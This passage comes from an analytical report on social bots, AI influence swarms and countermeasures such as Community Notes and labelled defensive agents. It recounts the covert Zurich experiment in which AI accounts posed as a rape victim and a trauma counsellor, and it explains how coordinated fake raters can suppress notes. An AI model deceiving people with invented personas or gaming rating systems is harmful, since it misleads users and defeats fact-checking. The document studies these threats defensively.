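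Readers who discount too little can become confident of a falsehood. If each bot picks its side at random, about one thread in seven will have at least 55 of its hundred posts backing the false claim. A reader who assumes that people wrote every post would then put the odds at 58 to 1 or higher in favour of the falsehood, whereas a reader who discounted correctly would put them at only 1.5 to 1 when the split is 55 to 45. An attacker with more bots than the other side doesn't have to rely on luck to get such a majority.

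Discounting posts too heavily also does damage. Suppose bots write only 10 percent of the posts but a reader believes they write 90 percent. A hundred posts typically split 59 to 41 in favor of the true claim, which justifies odds of about 700 to 1 for it, but the suspicious reader arrives at odds of only about 2 to 1. A forum's reputation for being full of bots can therefore lead readers to disregard most of the evidence in it, even when there are few bots.

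### Do readers discount by the right amount?

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, asked people to judge whether each of twenty social media profiles belonged to a bot or a person. Participants' average estimate of the share of social media accounts that were bots rose from 31.9 percent before the task to 37.8 percent afterwards. Twitter's figure for false and spam accounts was 5 percent, and an academic estimate for 2017 put automated accounts between 9 and 15 percent. Participants also became less confident that they could recognise bots, and those whose confidence rose did slightly worse at the task.

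This suggests that readers discount too much. But the experiment had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing the profiles, and it measured only immediate effects. The students in Capture the Narrative ran bots for four weeks, and Vassar and colleagues found no significant change in how common or influential the students thought bots were. The estimates also concern the share of accounts that are bots, while dilution depends on the share of posts that bots write. Someone who thinks a third of accounts are bots may be too suspicious of the average account and not suspicious enough of a thread in which a few bots write most of the comments.

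Some people check accounts they suspect of being bots. Botometer, a free service from Indiana University, scored Twitter accounts from 0 to 1 for how automated they looked. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed about 1.2 million checks from September 2020 to June 2023, after filtering out bulk requests. Most accounts were checked only once, but on 1,859 occasions at least five people checked the same account on the same day. The platform had suspended 22.3 percent of the accounts in this group by August 2026, compared with an estimated 12.9 percent of checked accounts in general, so shared suspicion was evidently better than guesswork.

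Repeated checks were a less reliable sign of a bot when the account belonged to someone who argues. Among accounts checked several times in a day, those that mostly replied to others had the lowest typical bot score, 0.48. Elmas suggests that crowds who check a combative opponent are usually checking a human. A score near the middle of the scale is weak support for that, but volunteer counterspeakers also argue in replies, so they may attract unfounded suspicion.

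Botometer users checked political accounts unusually often and Korean pop fan accounts unusually rarely, although fan accounts post a lot of repetitive material. Suspicion may depend on what an account argues for as well as how mechanical it looks, but users may also have seen more political accounts than fan accounts. The log ends in June 2023, so most of the checks predate bots that can hold a conversation.

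People also suspect others of using AI when no AI tools have been provided. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI tools, and the others had one of four: a chatbot, suggested replies, feedback on drafts or conversation starters. Participants in the groups without tools thought that 13.8 percent of the others were using AI. In the groups with tools, the figure was between 38 and 44 percent.

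### When doubt spreads to true statements

A good rebuttal should lower belief in a false claim and leave belief in true ones alone. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken et al., 2024) tested whether common responses to misinformation do both. The researchers surveyed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant in the treatment groups saw two Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale.

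In the United States, fact-checks that focused on who had made a false claim lowered ratings of false statements by 0.35 points, but they also lowered ratings of true statements by 0.11. Fact-checks that focused on the claim itself worked equally well against false statements and did not significantly lower ratings of true ones. In Poland, only the claim-focused fact-checks made people doubt true statements. This reversal looks more like chance than a reason to prefer one style. In Hong Kong, neither kind had a significant effect.

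Whether the extra doubt helps readers depends on how much of what they read is false. If losing a point of belief in a true statement is as bad as losing a point of belief in a false one is good, the American fact-checks that focused on the source do more good than harm only where at least about a quarter of statements are false. Hoes and colleagues point out that most people mainly encounter reliable news, so general scepticism could do them more harm than good. In a thread that an influence operation has flooded, the same scepticism could protect them.

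When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, every effect had disappeared, including the drop in false beliefs. Participants' general trust in institutions such as science and the press had mostly not changed in the first place. Someone who watches bots contradict each other every evening might not recover in a week, but the study couldn't test this because participants saw only two posts, once.

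People with something to hide can benefit when everybody knows that fakes are common, because they can dismiss true evidence as fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, credits the idea to the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who reasoned that false claims of fakery become more believable as the public learns more about realistic fakes.

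In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians facing a scandal benefit from calling the story fake. They proposed that the claim could work either by making voters unsure what had happened or by rallying loyal supporters against the accusers. Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, reports that politicians who falsely called the story fake kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. This held for voters of different parties, but the tactic was less successful against video evidence, and in one of the experiments a fact-check eliminated the gain.

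Comment sections are mostly text, so they contain little of the evidence that best resisted the tactic. If the vaccination van really had made a child ill, its operators could dismiss the child's mother as another Marta. The experiments did not test that accusation, but people make it. In October 2022, Elon Musk polled his Twitter followers on a peace proposal for Ukraine and blamed a "bot attack" when the vote went against him. Later that month, Elmas's data show a burst of checks on Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts, including that of Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president. Musk was in another dispute with Ukrainian officials at the time, so his remark about the poll may not have caused the burst.

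Counterspeech bots that expose fake accounts could add to the problem. Each correct exposure reminds readers that fakes are common, which may make them more likely to believe false accusations, like those French and Russian trolls made against real Central Africans. The fact-checking result suggests that publishing the evidence for each exposure, so that people can check it, would be a partial remedy.

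### Attention and participation

Comments can initially draw readers in. In a Facebook field experiment, *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) found that showing comments under a post raised the share of users who clicked to expand it by about 0.05 percentage points from a baseline of 0.25 percent, a relative increase of a fifth. If automated comments have the same effect, the first few could attract readers to a thread, even if later ones make it tedious.

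In Møller and colleagues' experiment with discussion groups, all four AI tools made comments longer, and the chatbot raised the average from about 19 words to 29. No tool improved participants' opinion of other people's comments, two lowered it, and dislikes rose with all four. The researchers also report that conversations deteriorated after AI entered a thread, even for people who weren't using it. But participants said that the chatbot and the suggested replies would make them more likely to join online discussions. The experiment could hardly have detected people withdrawing from discussions, since participants had signed up for three timed conversations.

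AI agents that take part on their own can also encourage people to participate. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had 221 students post in nine discussion threads over four days, with or without AI agents. Without agents, 63 percent of the students got no reply to anything they wrote, compared with 21 to 27 percent with agents. Some of that drop is presumably automatic, because the agents were replying too. However, the students' own posts also became more varied, which counting the agents' replies cannot explain. The agents asked questions and told stories. Nobody had instructed them to win an argument for a hidden client, so the result mainly shows that software in a thread need not put people off.

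Most evidence for fatigue and withdrawal is self-reported. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports a survey of people who use online communities to share knowledge, in which around half said they ignored posts they suspected were written by AI. More than half preferred to avoid AI material and worried that its spread would make people less willing to contribute. Ignoring suspect posts is a sensible way to save time, but it means readers also ignore people whose writing looks automated.

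Participants in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing aid for mental health forums, expected that once such tools were widely available, people seeking help would start to doubt replies that humans had written unaided. The researchers call this "authorship spillover". The false suspicions in Møller's groups make the participants' forecast plausible.

Digg, a site where users vote on links, partly blamed bots when it laid off staff in March 2026, little more than a year after announcing its comeback. Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reports that its chief executive described an unprecedented influx of AI agents and automated accounts that undermined the site's votes and comments. He also said that Digg had failed to establish itself against larger rivals. A struggling company has a reason to emphasise the bots, and the announcement does not separate users who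 left because of them from users who never came.

None of these studies increased the number of bot posts step by step and recorded when readers left, so the contest model's assumption that each post lowers the value of the audience by a cent is still a guess.

### What happened on r/changemyview

People on the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there to test how persuasive language models were. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) count 34 accounts and more than 1,500 comments, about 13 a day. The software inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their past posts and tailored its arguments to them. Some accounts used invented identities, including those of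 a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

In the experiment, automated accounts covertly argued with real people in a real forum, but they served no influence operation and nobody ran bots against them. The community seems to have functioned as usual while the experiment lasted, and members gave the accounts deltas.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators informed the forum on 26 April, and their announcement drew about 1,500 comments. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes trust as a theme in some of the comments. It also quotes Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, who asked whether members would still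 trust that they were talking to people and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the importance of the subject justified doing so. They said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. The university had given the lead investigator a formal warning, but it described the risks as minimal and at first declined to oppose publication. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university later told 404 Media that the results would not be published.

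One reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article wrote that if such bots became common, "I at least would become unpersuadable". Another objected that an argument's effect comes from its words, whoever wrote them. Each view is reasonable for a different kind of comment. Readers can judge a chain of reasoning without knowing who wrote it, but a personal story is worth nothing if the person telling it doesn't exist.

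People lost trust because they discovered the bots, not because of the number of bot posts, since 13 comments a day could not have overwhelmed a forum of that size. A charity whose counterspeech bots posed as local parents would risk the same reaction. But the evidence for lost trust consists of complaints and worries. Announcing the experiment produced a burst of participation, and only a comparison of posting before and after April 2025 could show whether people then withdrew. People were also angry about the invented traumas and the lack of consent, so the case doesn't show how they would react to bots alone.

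### Where sceptical readers go

Some loss of trust may be an improvement. Members of r/changemyview who believed the invented trauma counsellor were trusting too much, and a more sceptical reader might have asked for a source. Readers who become suspicious of anonymous posts can also turn to publishers who print under their own names.

In a field experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, found that raising concern about AI-made misinformation lowered readers' trust in news by 0.1 standard deviations, including trust in the newspaper itself. Yet their daily visits to its site rose 2.5 percent immediately afterwards, and five months later about a third fewer had cancelled their subscriptions than would otherwise have done so. The researchers favour the explanation that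 a reliable source becomes more valuable when unreliable ones multiply. One of the four works for the newspaper, and its subscribers already have a quality paper to turn to, which other readers may lack.

Some predict that bots arguing with bots will make trust collapse, but no one has yet measured such an effect. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which draws on about 97,500 people in 48 markets, puts the share who trust most news at 37 percent, three points lower than a year earlier and the lowest since the survey began measuring it in 2015. The share of people concerned about telling real from fake online rose to 62 percent. The report links the fall in trust to political instability, attacks on journalists and the shift towards getting news from social media, where only 22 percent trust it.

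The same survey shows little sign that distrust makes people leave. The share who sometimes or often avoid the news stayed at 42 percent, and social media and video networks became the most widely used source of news for the first time. Interest in news has fallen by 13 points since 2021, possibly from fatigue, but much of that period came before AI agents were running fake accounts. People seem willing to keep reading what they don't believe because it is convenient. However, the survey covers news, not posting in forums, where people can stop contributing but keep reading.

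Trust in the most popular individual news outlets has held up better than trust in news overall, which fits the German experiment. A newspaper can establish whether the van made any children ill, but it is less likely than a local thread to tell a parent what the neighbours think. If those neighbours have stopped posting because nobody believes they are real, the parent has no easy way to find out.

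## How platforms respond, from account removal to AI-written notes

A platform can see what the readers of a thread cannot, such as the phone number used to open Marta's account and how many other accounts log in from the same device. It can use this information to make accounts harder to get, to limit how much each one posts, and to label or remove them. It can also rank material by who approves of it instead of how many accounts do, so that neither side can gain visibility just by running more accounts.

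X has tried this kind of ranking on a large scale in Community Notes, where users write and rate corrections to other people's posts. AI systems now write about half of the corrections readers see. This is the closest real example of a working counterspeech bot, since openly automated writers answer false posts in public. But notes don't allow a back-and-forth argument, and nobody knows how many of the corrected posts come from influence bots.

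### The price of an account

An influence operation pays for an account once and spreads the cost over every post the account makes before the platform removes it. A working account that costs ten dollars, for example, adds one cent to the cost of each post if it survives for 1,000 posts, but a dollar if the platform catches it after ten. The lone attacker in the contest model had no reason to run bots at that price. Identity checks make accounts more expensive and detection shortens their lives, so each measure increases the other's effect on the cost per post.

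*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, reports that anyone who runs an AI note writer must verify an email address and a phone number. This doesn't prove that each account belongs to a different person, and an operation can buy accounts that someone else has already verified. A verification badge can also help an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *The architecture of lies*, the European Union says malicious actors exploited X's verification system to mislead users. Still, nine in ten of the accounts that IntelEye bought did not work, which suggests that platforms' checks hinder attackers somewhat.

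X bases each AI note writer's daily limit on how raters judged its notes, rather than using a flat limit per account, which is easy to evade by opening more accounts. A writer's score is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total. The total excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A writer with 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 80 undecided scores 10 percent and may submit 50 notes a day. At 20 percent, the limit rises to 500. Human writers, who don't have this quota, would average about 1.4 percent on a similar measure.

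Under this rule, a writer that spams reduces its own allowance, but operators can still run several accounts, as X itself does. The rule also depends on raters whom the writer doesn't control, which ordinary comment sections lack.

### What removal achieves

In August 2026, X said it had found 200,000 inauthentic Chinese accounts. Moon (2026), in *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*, reports that only about 200 of them focused on opposition to AI data centres, the subject that made the news. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, warns against treating large account totals as a sign of influence, because evidence of effort does not establish impact.

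Platforms often remove accounts after people have already seen what they posted. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people watched it within a day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation when people asked about it, and suspending the account on X could not correct their answers. The group may not have been targeting the chatbots, but an operation that did could keep a claim circulating even after platforms suspended every account that posted it.

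Account removal can fail on a small platform, as it did at Digg, which partly blamed bots for its layoffs in March 2026. Its relaunched site, still in public beta, shut about two months after opening on 14 January, as TechSpot (2026) reports. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said that spammers arrived within hours because Google still gave weight to links from Digg, according to Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026). Chowdhry (2026), in *Digg*, adds that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and hired outside vendors, but still could not keep bots out of the voting, which determined what readers saw.

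The spammers Digg described wanted search traffic, not political influence, so the case shows what automated accounts can do to a forum but not how a state would use them.

### Covert counterspeech breaks the same rules

Facebook's rule against deceptive accounts applies regardless of what they post, so it covered the French network in the Central African Republic as well as the Russian one. The evidence that investigators use, such as shared devices and stolen profile pictures, can show that one operator controls fifty accounts posing as unrelated people, but not whether their posts are true.

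A platform could in principle exempt fake accounts that post only accurate corrections. It would then have to judge the accuracy of every post, and every operator would have a reason to claim the exemption. Iranian state-aligned operators already describe their propaganda as explanation, and IntelEye called its accounts defensive research.

Enforcement can favour a counterspeaker that works openly. Its account can last for years, which lowers the account's cost per post, while a covert rival has to keep paying to replace removed accounts. In the contest model, if one side's posts cost half as much as the other's, it writes twice as many. This advantage disappears if the platform's spam filters can't distinguish the open bot from the hidden ones.

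### Labels and the EU's disclosure rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that they used AI. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must also disclose this, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

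These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026 (EU DisinfoLab, *Disinfo Update*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments passed that summer, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but kept this date for disclosure. Its one exception gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the detectable marks.

The charity's bot and Marta would therefore both have to identify themselves to European readers. This is easier to enforce against the charity, which has an address and a reputation, than against Marta's operator, who is two countries away and already lying about who Marta is. An operator can also run a freely available model privately and remove the marks or never add them. Enforcement against the companies that make the models is easier, but it has started unevenly. EU DisinfoLab cites a report that only some AI companies have provided the public detection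 tools that new rules require.

Watermarks in text may also cause false accusations. Anthropic plans to put a pattern into Claude's wording that is detectable with a secret key, and the technology blogger John Gruber objected that this risks flagging human writing as AI-made. But without labels, readers are bad at spotting bots. Help Net Security describes an experiment on the social network Mastodon in which people who tried to identify AI bots in political discussions were wrong 58 percent of the time.

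Labeling a bot's writing doesn't necessarily make readers dismiss it. X shows raters a notice in purple text when AI has written a note, but they have still tended to prefer AI notes to human ones.

### Rewarding agreement instead of volume

Community Notes began in 2021. Any enrolled contributor can propose a note on a post, with a link to a source, and other contributors rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows the note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it well, a method called bridging. Facebook and TikTok have adopted versions of the system.

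Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out the formula, which counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0:

predicted rating = baseline + rater leniency + note quality + rater viewpoint × note viewpoint

The software uses only the ratings to find the values on the right-hand side of the equation that best reproduce them. A rater's viewpoint is a number inferred from past ratings, and on X it roughly follows the division between left and right. Under the basic rule, X publishes a note if its quality is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

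Suppose the charity proposes a note under Marta's post, saying that the hospital has admitted no children made ill by the van. Let the baseline be 0.2, close to the value on the real site, and assume that no rater is especially lenient or strict. People who favour vaccination have a viewpoint of +1 and sceptics have −1. Ninety supporters all rate the note helpful and ten sceptics all rate it unhelpful. The formula fits these ratings if

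0.2 + quality + viewpoint = 1

0.2 + quality − viewpoint = 0

Adding the two equations gives a quality of 0.3, and subtracting them gives a viewpoint of 0.5. The note fails both tests, although 90 percent of its raters liked it. Another 900 supporters would not help, because the two equations would stay the same.

If no sceptics rate the note, only the first equation remains, and many combinations of quality and viewpoint satisfy it. The software chooses among them by penalising large values, five times as heavily for quality as for viewpoint, so it attributes most of the praise to the raters' politics.

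| Ratings of the note | Share who found it helpful | Quality | Viewpoint | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 90 supporters and 0 of 10 sceptics find it helpful | 90% | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |
| 90 of 90 supporters find it helpful, and no sceptics rate it | 100% | 0.13 | 0.67 | No |
| 35 of 50 supporters and 35 of 50 sceptics find it helpful | 70% | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |

The real system estimates everyone's viewpoint at the same time and adds checks, including a filter that holds back notes whose early support comes mainly from one side.

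Bridging therefore stops a bot network from pushing its own posts up a page through volume. It also requires raters to agree before a false claim can be corrected. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. One post got 4.6 million views. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, reports that dozens of people wrote notes correcting the claim, but X published none because the raters could not agree on facts that anyone could check.

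Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed 1.9 million notes, compared them with political data from 13 countries, and concluded that Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design, creating risks in electoral processes. An influence operation could therefore avoid notes by choosing subjects on which people already disagree, as many operations do anyway.

### What the AI writers add

X announced in July 2025 that outsiders could submit notes through software, and accepted the first AI writer that September. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and described the people behind them as hobbyists and researchers. But DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.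 Miller and colleagues confirm that X's own system, the Community Writer, produced 52 percent of the notes shown in June.

The Community Writer first estimates which posts are likely to get a published note. Two versions of Grok, X's language model, then research these posts and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that look weak or unnecessary. After submitting the notes, the software checks their ratings every minute and deletes those that seem bound to fail. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines a newer pilot in which a model drafts a note and human contributors rate it and help revise it.

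Two outside studies compared AI notes with human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) used all the notes from September 2025 to March 2026. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that X published, across all posts | 18.0% | 8.9% | Purnell |
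| Notes that X published, in a sample of shared posts | 13.1% | 18.0% | Li and Bakker |
| Typical time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours | Purnell |
| Ratings used per published note | 304 | 908 | Purnell |
| Critical raters who called the note unnecessary | 36.6% | 25.7% | Li and Bakker |

The first two rows seem to conflict. AI writers choose their posts, so their high publication rate across the whole site may be partly due to choosing easier ones. On posts that received both kinds of note, Li and Bakker's AI writer usually wrote its note later, because X gave it a post only after enough users had flagged it. Late notes get fewer ratings, which lowers their scores under the formula. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

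On the scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.1 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters praised the AI notes' sources and neutral language. They complained mainly that the AI writer corrected jokes and opinions, the same kind of false alarm that human reviewers had to screen out in the Polish experiment with GPT-4.

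Notes are published when different people find them helpful, which is not quite the same as being accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study that judged 97 percent of a sample of human-written notes about Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But the Columbia Journalism Review found AI note writers making basic errors, such as calling Donald Trump a "private citizen" in a note that human raters kept from appearing. Another AI note writer got the date of a protest video wrong and later posted a correction.

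Notes appear to work once readers see them. Miller and colleagues cite a 46 percent drop in reposts after a note appears. But *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that notes have historically arrived after about 80 percent of a post's engagement. If reposts follow the same timing, a note prevents only about 9 percent of them. The same paper cites a finding that 91 percent of posts with a proposed note never show one.

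The main delays in publishing a note come before and after the writing, which AI can do in minutes. X sends posts to AI writers when readers request a note or ask Grok about them. Even in the fastest of X's four feeds, half the posts are more than three hours old when they arrive. Volunteers then have to rate the note. X's AI writer still submits the earliest surviving note on 60 percent of the posts that both it and someone else try to correct. AI writers have helped raise the number of notes published each day by 86 percent.

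X's method for saving raters' time could widen the gap on divisive subjects. In the largest feed, the Community Writer discards 83 percent of posts as unlikely to get a published note. Many of these are probably harmless or obscure, but software that learns from past agreement may also learn to skip the false claims on which the two sides never agree.

### Could bots pose as a varied crowd?

To block a note, an attacker needs only enough accounts to pull its score below the threshold. In the example, 70 percent of each side found one note helpful. If bots supply one in seven of each side's ratings and always choose "not helpful", that note's average rating falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Its quality falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which is no longer enough.

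Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings to test whether false raters could suppress helpful notes. The false raters behaved normally except when they saw a helpful note from the side they wanted to silence. They suppressed 90 percent of the notes they targeted when they made up 5 to 19 percent of all raters, depending on how polarised the other raters were. X filters out raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, but the filter stopped working once there were enough false raters to change those verdicts.

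About 1.15 million people had rated notes by mid-2025, so 5 percent would be roughly 58,000 accounts. Meta found ten times that many dormant accounts in its Pakistani case. An attacker targeting only a few notes would need far fewer accounts. Half the AI notes in Li and Bakker's sample had 22 ratings or fewer, so one seventh of the ratings on such a note would be about three at most.

Indicator found five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election to remove notes from posts by the Conservative Party and its candidates, and they seem to have succeeded. They voted against 97 percent of the corrective notes on those posts, and an unusually high share of those notes disappeared. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and some of the accounts' objections to the notes were correct. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a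 small share of users supply a large share of all ratings, so a few bots that rate often might have more influence than their number suggests.

Getting a false note published would be harder. The bots would need rating histories that placed some of them on each side, and they would have to outweigh the real people on both. Language models make it easier to maintain two sets of plausible opinions for months. Truong and colleagues simulated only accounts that vote notes down, so their results don't show how many bots this would take. There is no documented case of a bot network doing this.

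### Asking Grok

Some readers reply to a post to ask Grok whether it is true, rather than waiting for a note. Grok answers in the thread.

Grok answers when someone asks, so a bystander has to start this kind of automated counterspeech, which limits how far it can escalate. But an influence bot can also ask, and word the question to suit its client. Grok's answers also don't need approval from the other side, which is what gives a note its legitimacy. In the case of the Talarico video, Gemini and Copilot repeated the claim before reliable sources had addressed it, and any chatbot that relies on web search could make the same mistake.

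Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Requests, new notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch, according to research cited by Indicator. The programme was already declining, and one of the research teams says its data do not establish that Grok was the cause. If readers stop rating notes, more AI writers won't help, because there won't be enough ratings to decide whether their notes should be shown.

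Relying on one company's models creates a further risk. Grok answers readers' questions and drafts most of the AI notes, and 2.6 percent of the human notes in Li and Bakker's sample linked to Grok. The same error could therefore reach a reader through a Grok reply, an AI note and a human note, which would appear to be separate sources.

### What platforms gain from bots

Bots inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue, so a company that removes 200,000 accounts also makes itself look smaller. A large platform can probably host many more fake accounts than Digg could before users leave.

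X's incentives conflict unusually sharply because it invests in correcting false posts and also pays some users for posts that attract attention. DiResta would have to pay X for access to many of the posts her note-writing bot needs as evidence. She describes this position as "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post". X's owner, Elon Musk, amplified the false claims about the Los Angeles count.

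Community Notes is also cheap for the company because volunteers do the rating. Purnell estimates that AI notes could save between $577,000 and $3.4 million in professional fact-checking labour. Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States when it introduced its own notes.

X publishes its code and ratings, which allowed outsiders to discover the five British accounts and test the formula's weaknesses. Truong and colleagues could not run the same tests on Meta's or TikTok's version because neither company gives researchers the data.

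## The proposal for openly labelled defensive agents

An AI-written Community Note reaches readers only after volunteers who usually disagree have approved it, and the AI that wrote it cannot join the argument below the post. In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues consider a more direct defence, in which AI agents openly publish answers to a manipulation campaign.

The proposal is meant to counter campaigns by malicious AI swarms, which it defines as sets of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The agents keep lasting identities and memories. They coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, and they adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's responses. They need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. The agent that imitated an Iranian activist on Telegram in 2026 had a memory and a lasting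 identity, but it was not a swarm because it played only one person.

Schroeder and colleagues then give two reasons why "pro-social swarms" can't simply counter the malicious ones. Online attention often rewards outrage, fear and group identity, so a manipulator's posts tend to spread further than civil or nuanced ones. Honest actors also must not deceive people, impersonate them or exploit their emotions, which is how malicious swarms get results. They say only that these factors "might skew" the contest towards the attackers, and they test neither.

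### What the agents would be allowed to do

The defensive agents would step in where other protections had failed. They would publish watermarked counter-messages that named their source, warn the communities under attack, and teach people to recognise manipulation, sometimes before a campaign began.

Schroeder and colleagues call defensive agents "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure", because a government could use the same agents to suppress dissent or promote itself. They would allow them only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign, and a clear watermark on everything the agents publish. The agents should act only where someone has detected and verified manipulation, and should favour precision over volume. A flood of defensive messages could drown out human voices as thoroughly as an attack would, a concern the contest model supports.

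In an earlier draft, Schroeder and colleagues also called for a human in the loop. Their published conditions omit this, though independent oversight might include it. The Polish experiment suggests the condition would be worth restoring, since human reviewers there had to reject many of GPT-4's drafts.

Most of their other measures would make swarms easier to find or less profitable, without requiring anyone to argue with a bot. Platforms would continuously run detectors that look for suspicious coordination instead of judging what is true, and outsiders would audit the detectors. Users could switch on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. Researchers would test the detectors against simulated attacks. Cryptographic checks could let people prove they are human without giving their names, and an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic and civil society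 groups, would publish verified incidents. Platforms would also stop paying for swarm content and discount fake engagement in their rankings.

### How much does honesty cost?

An honest chatbot can change minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had about 2,200 Americans talk to GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model responded to the specific evidence each person gave. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

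Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied what makes such conversations persuasive, using 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade and instructing it well mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual. The most effective instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, which an honest agent can do. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so a defender has to find and remove errors that an influence bot can leave in.

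Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and stayed for it, unlike someone scrolling past Marta's comment. Short unsolicited replies had much weaker effects in the trials on X. The experiments are therefore better evidence for an agent that people can choose to question than for one that joins a thread uninvited.

They also leave out the fact that an honest agent can't fake a crowd. An influence operation can have fifty invented neighbours say that the vaccination van made children ill, while fifty labelled replies from one health authority still express only that authority's opinion. Schroeder and colleagues expect false consensus to be among a swarm's main tactics, because people are often swayed more by what their peers seem to believe than by evidence. If so, the ban on impersonation does little to limit a defender's arguments but greatly reduces how much support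 it can appear to have. A defensive agent could partly make up for this by showing that the neighbours are fake, or by citing a real survey of local opinion if one exists.

### Does a label weaken the message?

Until recently, people seemed to be more sceptical of a message when they were told that AI wrote it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes this as a common finding.

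Newer experiments have had different results. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label, and about one point compared with the human label. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the experiment could not rule out that the AI label reduced support by nearly three points compared with the human label.

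Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measured. Some studies in the survey asked people which arguments they preferred or found persuasive, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their views. Someone can think less of a message because a machine wrote it and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people had firm opinions. Older participants in their study did react worse to the AI label than to the human one.

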